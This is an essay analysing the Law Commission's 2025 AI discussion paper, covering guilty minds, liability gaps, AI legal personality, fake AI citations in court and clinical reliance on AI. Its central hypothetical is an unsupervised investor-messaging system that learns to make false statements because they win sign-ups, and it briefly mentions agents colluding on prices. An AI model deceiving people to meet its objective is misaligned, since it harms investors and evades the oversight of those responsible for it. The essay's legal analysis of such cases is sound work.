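# The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper on AI: guilty minds, reliance on AI outputs, and proof

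## What the Law Commission's paper is and the legal ideas it starts from

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law*, published on 31 July 2025, is a discussion paper on the problems that artificial intelligence (AI) creates for the law of England and Wales. The Commission is an independent body that Parliament created in 1965 to keep that law under review and recommend reforms; government and Parliament then decide whether to act. Laura Burgoyne managed the small team that produced the paper. Michael Workman, on secondment from the law firm Steptoe, was the lead lawyer, and Saiba Ahuja was the research assistant.

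The paper has no legal force, so a judge may read it or ignore it, as with a textbook. The Commission describes it as "intentionally high-level" and raises questions without making proposals, hoping to start a wider discussion and find the areas that most need reform. In the announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Commission's Chair, Sir Peter Fraser, called the paper a step towards reform "where it is required", leaving open the possibility that some areas of law don't need to change.

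*AI and the Law* comes before the first step of a full Commission project. In *Product liability*, for example, which was still pending when the paper came out, the Commission published terms of reference in December 2025 and provisional proposals in October 2026. It is taking responses until 14 January 2027 and expects to send recommendations to Parliament late that year.

The paper is about 23 pages long without the endnotes. It begins by explaining what AI is, then discusses the legal problems under three themes: the autonomy and adaptiveness of AI systems, how people interact with and rely on them, and the data that developers use to train them. It ends with a speculative section on whether an AI system could become a legal person.

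### Autonomy, adaptiveness and opacity

For much of the twentieth century, AI mostly meant rule-based systems. Programmers wrote down what a human expert knew as symbols and rules, which determined how the system got from input to output. A program that grants a benefit to anyone with an income below a set figure works this way. The same input produces the same output, and a programmer can look up the rule to see why.

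In machine learning, developers give a model a large body of data instead of writing rules for it, and the model gets better at a task as it processes the data. The large language models behind chatbots are machine-learning models trained mainly on text. The Law Commission bases its legal argument on three features that result from building systems this way.

Autonomy is a system's ability to complete objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. The Commission gives the example of an AI agent told to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, and books flights through a web browser. It might negotiate the room price with the hotel's own agent, and no human needs to see any of this. The agents of two competing companies could also agree on a common price without either company knowing.

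Adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so change outputs over time. The Commission's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat professional players of the board game Go. In one match it played a move that expert observers thought unwise but that later proved sound, using a strategy nobody had taught it. Later versions were given only the rules of the game and learned by playing against themselves.

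The AlphaGo example mostly concerns learning before release, but the legal worry is often about learning after release. A developer can test a finished model and report the results, but if the model keeps changing while a customer uses it, those results no longer fully describe it. The Commission's definition covers both situations, so it helps to check which one each of its examples involves.

Opacity is the difficulty of finding out how or why a system produced an output. It sometimes arises because developers keep the details of expensive models secret. But full disclosure would not remove it, because a modern model is such a large mathematical function that even its designers may be unable to say what led to a given answer. Opacity therefore creates difficulties of proof.

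In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding Legal Statement that defines AI differently from the discussion paper. The statement covers liability for AI harms in English private law, the law that governs claims between people and businesses. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". It looks for unpredictable outputs, opaque reasoning and limited user control, whether or not machine learning produced them. The two definitions overlap heavily. The UKJT's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* lists as consultees an expert group that included Workman, the discussion paper's lead lawyer.

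The Commission's technical description dates from July 2025, so its remarks on what models cannot do may not hold in December 2026. It described agents as a technology under development, with early versions already on sale. A year later, the law firm Freshfields described a shift from AI that assists human decisions towards systems that decide and act themselves under human oversight. The human then supervises a process and may never consider the individual decision, which makes the Commission's questions about autonomy more pressing than they were in 2025.

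### The mental element

It matters that no human considered the individual decision, because in most crimes, and some civil claims, the prosecutor or claimant must prove a mental element (*mens rea*), the state of mind that the law requires alongside the act. Strict liability offences are exceptions, but LexisNexis, in *State of mind*, notes a presumption that an offence requires a mental element unless the law clearly indicates otherwise. The mental element concerns legal culpability, which the journal article *Criminal intent and psychiatric evidence* distinguishes from moral blame, so a person with an admirable motive can still have the guilty state of mind.

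Intention has no statutory definition. It covers the results a person aims at, and it can also cover a result the person does not want but foresees as virtually certain. In the second case, the jury may choose whether to find intention, according to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press. Someone who blows up an airliner to collect the insurance on its cargo can intend the passengers' deaths in this second sense, even while hoping they survive.

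Knowledge is about facts: a woman who buys a bicycle after watching the seller steal it knows that she is buying stolen goods.

A defendant is reckless if they are aware of a risk and take it when doing so is unreasonable in the circumstances they know about. This test comes from *R v G* (2003). According to E-lawresources' page *R v G & R*, two boys aged 11 and 12 lit some old newspapers outside a Co-op, threw them under a wheelie bin and left, assuming that the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and did more than £1 million of damage. Under the older rule in *Caldwell* (1982), a court could convict people who had given no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to others. The House of Lords, then the highest court, abandoned that rule and quashed the boys' convictions. According to the Law Gazette's report, under the heading *Disclosure of information by prosecution*,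 it was neither moral nor just to convict a defendant on the basis of what someone else would have realised. The result could have been different if the boys had realised that the shop might catch fire and left anyway.

The leading case on dishonesty is *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won £7.7 million at the card game Punto Banco. His associate pretended to be superstitious and persuaded the croupier to turn certain cards round, which let Ivey recognise the valuable ones by tiny differences along their edges. The casino refused to pay, and the UK Supreme Court agreed that he had cheated. It also restated the test for dishonesty. A court first establishes what the person knew or believed about the facts, and then asks whether the conduct was honest by the standards of ordinary decent people. An earlier test had also asked whether the defendant realised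 that ordinary people would disapprove, but the court dropped that part because it favoured defendants with the lowest standards. Ivey admitted his technique, and the judges said they would have found him dishonest had the case required it.

Recklessness and dishonesty each contain an objective standard, since the court decides for itself whether the risk was unreasonable or the conduct dishonest. But for all four mental states, the court must at some point consider what was in a particular person's mind.

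The Law Commission illustrates the consequence with perjury, the crime of lying on oath. The prosecution must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or believed it not to be true. So two witnesses could swear to the same false sentence, one lying and the other repeating a document she trusts, and only the liar would be guilty. If an AI system wrote the document, the court still asks what the witness knew, and any information the system had is irrelevant. The case is harder when a system composes and sends the false statement unaided, as in the Commission's example of automated messages to investors, because there may be no human who had the relevant state of mind.

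### Liability gaps

Under English law, a court cannot look at the AI system instead. Only natural persons (human beings) and legal persons such as companies have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties and to be a party to a lawsuit or prosecution. An AI system has none, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. The UKJT takes the same view and, as SCL reports, concludes that no one can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system cannot commit a wrong. Vicarious liability means answering for someone else's wrong without being at fault, as an employer does for an employee's. An employer may well answer for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

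Any legal liability must therefore fall on someone else. The Law Commission lists the developer of the model, the supplier of the data, the software company that builds the model into a product, the seller, and the user as candidates. A liability gap arises when an AI system causes harm and none of them is legally liable for it. The Commission thinks such gaps are more likely with highly autonomous and adaptive systems, but does not claim that they will occur.

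The paper's worked example is a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning a home. Its makers had tested it rigorously, it met every applicable standard, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of trials. Nobody can discover why the injury happened, though the robot may have mistaken the child for rubbish. The makers argue that they could not reasonably have foreseen the injury, which would defeat a claim in negligence. The Commission doubts that this argument works, because the law treats even very small risks as foreseeable and does not require anyone to foresee the exact mechanism. But the claimant must also show that the makers failed to take reasonable care, so the claim still fails if they took every reasonable precaution.

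The Commission cautions that the law already leaves many harms without a liable person when only humans are involved. A careful driver who injures a pedestrian, for example, may owe nothing. Whether a given gap in liability is unsatisfactory depends on the purposes for which the law imposes liability, and must be argued separately for each area of law.

The infant's family in the robot example could also try a claim outside negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, though the family would still have to prove a defect. Whittaker, a member of the UKJT's expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of the UKJT's statement, that the Act covers AI inside physical products such as robots. A patient harmed by a purely software-based diagnostic tool probably could not use the Act, because software alone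 is unlikely to count as "goods". The Law Commission's provisional proposals of October 2026 would close this gap by including AI systems in the definition of a product, however the supplier delivers them.

Sources disagree about how many other gaps exist. The UKJT concludes that existing private law is mostly adequate. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UKJT also considers a developer more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. This partly answers the fear that no one will be responsible as systems become more independent, though Whittaker concedes that highly autonomous and opaque systems remain the hardest cases. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had much less confidence in existing law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it called the legal landscape "patchy and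 confused" and said that people harmed by AI will be left without redress.

The committee and the UKJT considered partly different issues. The committee looked at discrimination, privacy and the use of AI by both public authorities and businesses, while the UKJT's statement left out public authorities and data protection. Criminal law was also outside the UKJT's remit, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which describes the draft statement. The UKJT's confidence therefore does not extend to the question of guilty minds.

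### Legal personality for AI systems

If gaps arise because an AI system is not a person in law, Parliament could in principle make it one. The Law Commission's paper ends with this "perhaps radical" option, which it discusses for about two pages without making a recommendation. Legal Futures gave the option more prominence by putting it in the headline of its article, *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*.

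Legal personality is a human invention, and the law already grants it to some non-humans, which makes the idea of granting it to AI less strange. Companies have it, with different rights and duties from those of human beings, and so do some temples in India and the Whanganui River in New Zealand. The European Parliament raised the possibility of legal personality for robots in 2017 but took it no further, and a group of experts objected in an open letter that this would be ethically and legally inappropriate.

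The Commission mentions that legal personality for AI systems could fill liability gaps, and that it could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for what their systems do. It also suggests that systems which could themselves be liable would have an incentive to develop safely. But it warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and that a claim against a system would be worth nothing unless the system had money or assets of its own.

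The innovation argument and the shield argument both concern the same effect, the separation of developers from liability. This attracts developers only to the extent that someone else bears the loss, so its merits depend on whether the system has enough funds or insurance to pay. The safety argument is weak for a different reason, because it depends on a system responding to the prospect of a judgment against it, and the Commission does not explain how that would work.

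Not every AI system would qualify for legal personality. A spam filter is a poor candidate, and an AI agent is perhaps a better one. Theorists have proposed thresholds based on a system's degree of autonomy, awareness and intentionality, but the Commission does not choose among these or say where the line should fall. In July 2025 it thought that current systems may not be advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but that AI was developing quickly enough to justify discussing the question early.

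Lawmakers would then have to decide what kind of legal person they were creating. It might have owners, as a company has shareholders, and the owners might have limited liability in return for registration and disclosure. Criminal courts would need a way to punish it, and civil courts would need a standard of care. The Commission wonders whether the obvious standard, that of a reasonable human professional, suits a system that is better than any professional at some parts of the job and worse at others.

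## How to establish intention, knowledge or recklessness when an AI system acted

Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to mislead people into investment agreements. The Law Commission uses this offence to show how nobody might be criminally liable for what an AI system does. In its example, a company hands all its communications with investors and potential investors to an autonomous, adaptive system. The system learns that people are more likely to sign agreements when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it starts making them. Nobody checks the messages it writes and sends, and no employee knows that any of them are false.

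To convict the company, the prosecution would have to prove that it made a statement, that the statement was false or misleading in a material respect, and that the company knew this or was reckless about it. The prosecution would also have to prove a second mental element, that the company intended the statement to induce someone to enter into or stay out of an investment agreement (or to use or not use rights under an investment), or was reckless as to whether it might. The maximum sentence for an individual is ten years.

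### Who made the statement

The Law Commission assumes that the company "made" the statements. This is probably right, but Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on behalf of a legal person.

The UKJT's Legal Statement covers this question for civil claims. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. That is less likely if the provider clearly labels the output as AI-generated and disclaims any review of it. The developer of the underlying model is unlikely to count as the maker of the statements.

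Courts abroad have also held businesses responsible for what their chatbots tell people. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* mentions a Canadian decision that made an airline liable for false statements by the chatbot on its website. DLA Piper (2026) reports a German case in which a chatbot falsely described two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. The doctors were managing directors of the company that ran the chatbot, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held them responsible in that role, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was a third party. Neither case was a criminal prosecution. Still, a system that handles all of a company's correspondence with investors, in the company's name, is a very clear case of authority.

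It is much less clear that any individual made the statements. A head of investor relations who approved the system eight months earlier neither wrote nor sent them. This matters because one route to convicting the company requires an individual to have committed the whole offence.

### Knowledge and recklessness

Knowledge is hard to prove here because the company did not look at the messages before they went out. For recklessness, the prosecution must show that the company was aware of a risk that the system would send false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks the prosecution could fail to show this too. The company knew that the system was making statements but was not aware of any particular one. And because the system adapts, the company might not have foreseen the risk or, given how the system was developed and trained, might have thought it so unlikely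 that taking it seemed reasonable.

The point about particular statements seems weaker than the Commission suggests. Suppose a company's system sends 200,000 messages a month, and the managers know from a trial before launch that one in 10,000 contains a materially false statement. They should expect about 20 false statements a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is about two in a billion. Yet each message is 99.99% likely to be true, so the managers do not know that any particular message is false.

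This rules out knowledge, but not awareness of a risk. A food company that knows one jar in 10,000 contains broken glass is aware of a risk to its customers, even though it does not know which jar or which customer. A defendant could reply that section 89 covers someone who makes "a statement" while reckless as to whether "it" is false, and that this must mean a statement the person had in mind. But on that reading, a director who signs a stack of investor letters unread, knowing that a few are false, would also escape liability, and it is hard to believe that Parliament intended that.

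So the main dispute would be about whether the managers took the risk unreasonably, which can't be decided from the error rate alone. If the human staff who used to write to investors made a false statement in one message in 1,000, the system has cut the monthly total from 200 to 20. But a jury might judge an invented rate of return, which the system includes because it helps make the sale, more harshly than a random slip in a table of fees. It would probably also want to know how easily the company could have discovered the false statements. If the company read 2,000 random messages a month, it would have only about an 18% chance of finding a false one in any given month, but about a 91% chance of finding at least one over a year.

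Unlike the invented company, the Commission's company has no measured error rate. Its system learned to make false statements, and nobody noticed. Would its managers be reckless if they knew only what everyone knows, that AI systems sometimes do surprising things? When discussing negligence, the Law Commission raises the possibility that every harm from an unpredictable system is reasonably foreseeable, since with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". That reasoning does not carry over to recklessness, because a court must find that the defendant actually foresaw the risk, whereas negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Managers with only this general knowledge can make the same argument as the boys in *R v G*, who knew about their fire but not about the danger to the shop.

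A specific warning, such as a statement in the supplier's manual that the system may overstate returns or an investor's complaint that a manager read, would make the managers aware of the relevant risk from then on. The Commission's example also leaves out liability for concealment. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 covers a person who dishonestly conceals material facts with the same aim of inducing an agreement, or recklessness about doing so. Managers who discovered the false statements and kept quiet so that investors would go on signing could therefore be guilty, regardless of who or what wrote the messages.

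A company that never measures its AI system's error rate is harder to convict than one that does, which creates an uncomfortable incentive not to measure it. English courts limit this advantage by treating someone who deliberately shuts their eyes to the obvious as knowing it. But the person must have actually suspected something, and a manager who was merely incurious may never have done so.

The mental element for inducing agreements is the easiest to prove on these facts. A company that uses a system to win investment intends its messages to persuade people to invest. If the system was only supposed to answer questions about existing accounts, the prosecution could rely instead on recklessness as to whether a message might induce someone to sign.

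### Attributing a state of mind to the company

A company has no mind, so a court has to find a human being whose state of mind counts as the company's. The rules for doing this, called the rules of attribution, have changed twice since 2023.

The traditional test comes from *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971). A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packs without the manager noticing, and charged a customer the full price. Tesco argued that the fault lay with "another person" and that the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords agreed, holding that only someone who represents the company's "directing mind and will" counts as the company, and that a shop manager does not. Willkie's *Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that courts applied the test narrowly and typically required the board, or a committee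 with authority delegated by the board, to be involved. This made large companies very difficult to convict, since their most senior people seldom handle the details.

From December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made a company guilty of a listed economic crime if one of its senior managers committed it while acting within the authority they had, or appeared to have. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that rule with one that covers every criminal offence. According to Willkie, a senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how to run, or in actually running, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that this depends on real influence rather than job title. According to an article on Mondaq, the directing mind test survives as a separate route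 to corporate liability.

Section 250 applies to organisations of every size, and having good compliance procedures is no defence. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company authorised or even knew about the crime. But the section applies only if a senior manager committed a crime, and in the Law Commission's example nobody did. The AI system cannot count as a senior manager, because a senior manager has to be an individual.

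The 2023 list already included section 89, so the 2026 Act changes very little for the Commission's example. Both versions of the senior manager rule help when the person with the awareness is below board level. In the invented example, suppose that the head of investor relations reads the trial results, sees the figure of 20 false statements a month and launches the system anyway. Under the *Tesco* test, that person might well be too junior to count as the company. Under section 250, their recklessness could be enough, provided that a court also accepts that they personally "made" the statements. This is the same difficulty about the individual maker, and the prosecution cannot avoid it by saying that the company made the statements, because section 250 applies only once the manager has committed the offence. A prosecutor might argue that someone who sets a machine to send messages makes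 the statements in them. That argument is plausible, but Willkie notes that the courts have yet to try even the basic senior manager test.

Awareness could also be split between people. An engineer might know the error rate but have no say over the launch, while the executive who approves the launch never sees the rate. English criminal law doesn't normally combine what several employees knew to make one guilty mind, so the company could escape liability even though its employees had all the necessary information between them.

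The offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the 2023 Act, has been in force since September 2025 and doesn't depend on the state of mind of anyone senior. A large organisation commits it when an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable fraud prevention procedures. But the offence still needs a human or corporate fraudster, since an AI system cannot commit fraud. Section 89 is also not among the frauds that trigger it, so the prosecution would have to prove a different crime, such as fraud by false representation.

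The mental element of that crime fits the invented example surprisingly well. Under the Fraud Act 2006, the person making a representation need only know that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. Someone who knows the system's error rate knows that any message might be untrue. The prosecution would also have to prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. A manager who honestly believed that the system was more accurate than the staff it replaced would have a good argument that they were not dishonest, but a junior salesperson who set it up to exaggerate would not. In the salesperson's case, a large company could be guilty of failing to prevent the fraud even though the salesperson is not a senior manager.

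### Whether existing criminal law can cope

The Law Commission cites the legal academic Mark Dsouza, who argues in a 2021 book chapter, "Don't Panic", that criminal law already has the resources to cope with AI, at least in the medium term.

The invented example gives this view some support. Somebody chose to launch the system, and the ordinary test of recklessness applies to that choice. The prosecution has to show what that person knew about the system and that it was unreasonable to go ahead. Juries deal with similar questions when a haulage company sends out lorries that it knows have doubtful brakes, and it does not matter in those cases that the lorry has no guilty mind.

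The best reply is that this works only when someone was aware of the risk. A haulier who ignores worn brakes usually knows the danger, because brakes wear out in known ways. But an adaptive system can start doing something nobody anticipated at launch, and the less its owners supervise it, the less likely anyone is to have the awareness that recklessness requires. The chapter also dates from 2021, before companies could buy agents that work unsupervised for long periods, so Dsouza's medium term may be nearly over.

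A defender of the existing law could accept all of this and still see no gap worth filling. Under *R v G*, people who did not realise the risk are meant to go free, even if they ought to have realised it. The investors' losses are then a matter for the civil courts and regulators. This seems fair for managers who were honestly surprised, but it is less convincing for a company that profits from the false statements and arranged its affairs so that nobody would read them. To hold that company criminally liable, Parliament could create an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from misleading investors, with a defence of reasonable procedures. Prosecutors would then not have to find a guilty individual, but companies would be convicted for what is really carelessness.

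### Civil claims that depend on a state of mind

A civil claimant has to prove the case only on the balance of probabilities, which makes it easier to infer what someone knew. Some civil claims still require a guilty or at least a knowing mind.

The Law Commission's example is knowing receipt, a claim against someone who received trust property knowing that it came from a breach of trust. Suppose a company's automated payment system accepts money from a trustee who is misusing a family trust, and no employee reads the warning signs in the payment details. As with perjury, the claim depends on what the relevant person knew, and information inside the system doesn't count by itself. The courts are somewhat flexible about the knowledge required and look for enough to make it unconscionable for the recipient to keep the benefit. Knowing receipt matters most when the company no longer has the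 money, because if it still has the money and gave nothing in return, the family can usually recover it without proving any knowledge.

For false statements, the nearest civil equivalent of section 89 is deceit, which the UKJT's Legal Statement covers. The statement is not binding, but it has more weight than an ordinary legal opinion. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) records that the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team avoided giving opinions on what the law should be. Because the statement does not cover criminal law, a prosecutor could apply its reasoning to section 89 only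 by analogy.

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or user is liable for deceit only if they intended the system to produce the false output, or were reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A&O Shearman explain that it can be enough that humans were sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives or in deploying it, even if nobody reviewed the message. That fits the argument about error rates, since it ties the state of mind to the system as a whole rather than to a single message.

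But recklessness has a narrower meaning in deceit than in *R v G*. In the leading case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company announced in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam power, because they believed that official consent was a formality. The consent never came, and investors lost their money. The House of Lords held that there was no deceit, since the directors had honestly believed what they said, however poor their reasons. Someone is reckless in this sense only if they do not care whether the statement is true. Managers who know that 20 statements a month are false can still honestly believe that each message is true, and they are right 99.99% of the time. They might therefore have a defence to deceit on facts that could convict them under section 89, if a jury thought the risk unreasonable, which would oddly make the civil claim harder to prove than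 the crime.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal came closer than any other senior court has to finding a state of mind behind an automated decision. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform. One of its directors had written in a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, for use when the program lacked market data. A fault at Quoine then cut off the data, and B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate to traders whose accounts were also automated. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which required proof that B2C2 knew the buyers were mistaken.

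No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer had known and intended, from when the program was written until the trades took place. The programmer had set the price as a precaution and wasn't trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He would have asked how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning the facts. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and in his view this was reason enough to undo the trades.

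The majority relied on the fact that B2C2's program was deterministic and always did exactly what its programmer had told it to do. If the program had learned its own pricing strategy, the programmer's intentions would have revealed much less. Under the majority's approach, a court would probably find that the Law Commission's company had no guilty knowledge, since nobody designed the system to make false statements. Lord Mance's approach would still work, but it is better suited to unwinding a bargain than to punishing a crime. English courts may follow either opinion or neither, and the UKJT offers no help because, as Whittaker notes, its statement excludes the formation of contracts by AI.

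### Civil claims that need no guilty mind

Investors who cannot prove deceit can still sue in negligence, where they need to show only that someone who owed them a duty was careless. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports the UKJT's suggestion that a court should look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the false output itself. On that approach, the court would examine the decision to launch the system without ever sampling its messages, and it would not matter that nobody realised the danger.

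Contract can go further and make a developer liable however careful it was. HSF Kramer give the example of a developer who promises that a system will reach a certain level of accuracy and is in breach if it falls short. Some other duties also bind a person who has taken every care. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) cites a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, which it cannot pass to someone else. If an AI tool harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if using the tool was not negligent.

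The investors' most useful claim may be under the Misrepresentation Act 1967. A person who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can claim damages under the Act unless the other party proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract. The investors therefore don't have to show what anyone at the company knew, and the company would struggle to prove reasonable belief if no one had read the messages or tested the system that wrote them.

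## How far people may rely on AI and how much they must check

In the investor example, nobody at the company read the messages its system sent. Most people who use AI do look at what it produces, and a court then has to decide whether they checked it carefully enough. The Law Commission starts with a situation it finds easy, in which a lawyer asks a chatbot to find cases or draft an argument and then cites court decisions that the chatbot invented. These decisions have convincing names, reference numbers and sometimes quotations.

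### False citations in court

The leading English authority is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two such cases together.

In *Ayinde*, a man was challenging Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed his application. His barrister, a trainee, filed a document that relied on five non-existent decisions, one of which had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The document also claimed that the council had to provide temporary housing, when the Housing Act says only that it "may". The council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases and eventually received an email, drafted by the barrister, that played the problem down as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

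The barrister denied using AI for her research, and the High Court never established where the cases came from. It saw two possibilities: she had deliberately included fake cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court. The court still chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because it could not examine how others had trained and supervised her in proceedings against her alone. It referred her and the law centre's solicitor to their regulators.

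The other case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, was a claim for £89.4 million. The claimant's side put 45 citations before the court, and 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or support the point. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were false, so this was not contempt, but it referred him and his firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

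Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. The High Court compared this duty with a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work.

The mildest sanction is public criticism, which the court thought would rarely be enough by itself. A judge can also make the lawyer pay the other side's wasted costs, strike out the case or refer the lawyer to a regulator. A lawyer can be jailed for up to two years for contempt, but carelessness is not contempt unless the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true. In the worst cases, a lawyer who deliberately deceives the court commits the crime of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

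The problem continued after the judgment. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 UK entries by 28 October 2026. Lee, a barrister, had known of only two or three in February 2025 and had expected better technology to make the problem fade. On a provisional classification, 64 entries concern people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Lawyers or law firms acting for others account for 18, and the other 18 are mixed or unclear.

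Professional discipline can therefore deal with only some of these incidents. The count does not measure how often AI research goes wrong, because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked the results properly. It includes suspected and disputed incidents, and leaves out any that nobody noticed. Some of the increase may come from judges and opponents looking harder for errors.

### When the system may know better than the professional

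Checking a citation is quick and gives a definite answer. The Law Commission gives a harder example, where checking is neither quick nor conclusive. An AI system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, but the doctor has doubts. The doctor might be sued for following the system if it is wrong, because a patient without cancer would go through chemotherapy, or for overruling it if it is right, because a cancer would go untreated.

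In practice, doctors have more than these two choices. A biopsy or a colleague's opinion would often settle the matter. A doctor who started chemotherapy because of one doubtful scan would be hard to defend, whether a human or a machine had read the scan. The dilemma is worst when further tests are slow or dangerous, or when there are too many patients to test them all, as in screening.

Even a very accurate screening tool can be wrong most of the time when it reports cancer. Suppose a tool detects 90% of cancers and clears 95% of people without cancer, and one person in 100 has the disease. Among 10,000 people, it flags 90 of the 100 who have cancer and 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Only about 15% of the people it flags have cancer, so a doctor has good reason to doubt a positive result. But only ten of the 9,415 people it clears have cancer, so a doctor needs better grounds to overrule a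 negative result.

The UKJT's Legal Statement applies the ordinary standard of professional negligence, which is what a reasonable member of the profession would have done. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), what is reasonable will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", and courts will rely on expert evidence and any guidance from regulators.

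The standard for doctors comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had not used a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about relaxants at the time, and the hospital won because a responsible body of them would have done the same. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added the requirement that such a body's opinion must withstand logical analysis.

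While a diagnostic tool is new and competent radiologists disagree about how far to trust it, *Bolam* could protect both a doctor who follows it and a doctor who overrules it. That protection shrinks as a standard practice develops. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* stresses the UKJT's view that what counts as reasonable care changes as new tools become normal, so a professional can be negligent for not using AI. One of the taskforce's examples is a radiologist who does not use an extremely effective cancer-detection system available at a reasonable cost. Another is an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among similar transactions too numerous to review by hand.

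Clyde & Co think a duty to use an AI system may be hard to reconcile with the requirement for human oversight when the system is more accurate than the doctor. But a doctor can have a duty to use the system without having to accept its result. A radiologist who runs the system, considers the result and rejects it because an old injury explains the shadow has met both requirements. One who rejects it on a hunch, despite good evidence that such hunches make results worse, would find it hard to meet the *Bolitho* requirement.

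The UKJT also expects professionals to investigate a system before relying on it. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that this matters especially when the system is new or comes from an untested provider. Professionals should be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the system works, and should make sure someone has tested it for the task. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, points out that professionals must still take care even if they have warned the client.

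A doctor can do all this and still follow a wrong output. Clyde & Co say the defence would then argue that the doctor had not breached their duty, so the claim against them should fail. The hospital may still be liable under its own duty to the patient. If it is, it may be able to recover a contribution from a developer that was at fault, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026).

### Do doctors improve on the system's answers?

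The case for requiring a doctor to review an AI system's output is strongest if the doctor and the system together do better than the system alone. The Law Commission cites evidence in an endnote that they do not. It reports that AI correctly diagnosed 92% of chest X-ray cases, compared with 74% for radiologists alone and 72% for radiologists with AI, and attributes these figures to Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

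The figures appear to come from a different study, which had nothing to do with X-rays. In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed patients from written case reports. ChatGPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for doctors who could use it and 74% for doctors who could not. The New York Times put the chatbot's average at 90% in a story that Slashdot reposted as *ChatGPT-4 Beat Doctors at Diagnosing Illness, Study Finds*. The Commission's 72% is probably a mistake for 76%. This matters because a score of 72% would mean that doctors did worse with AI, when they did slightly better. The relevant facts had also been selected for the case reports, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find them.

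Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone than to have a radiologist decide with AI help.

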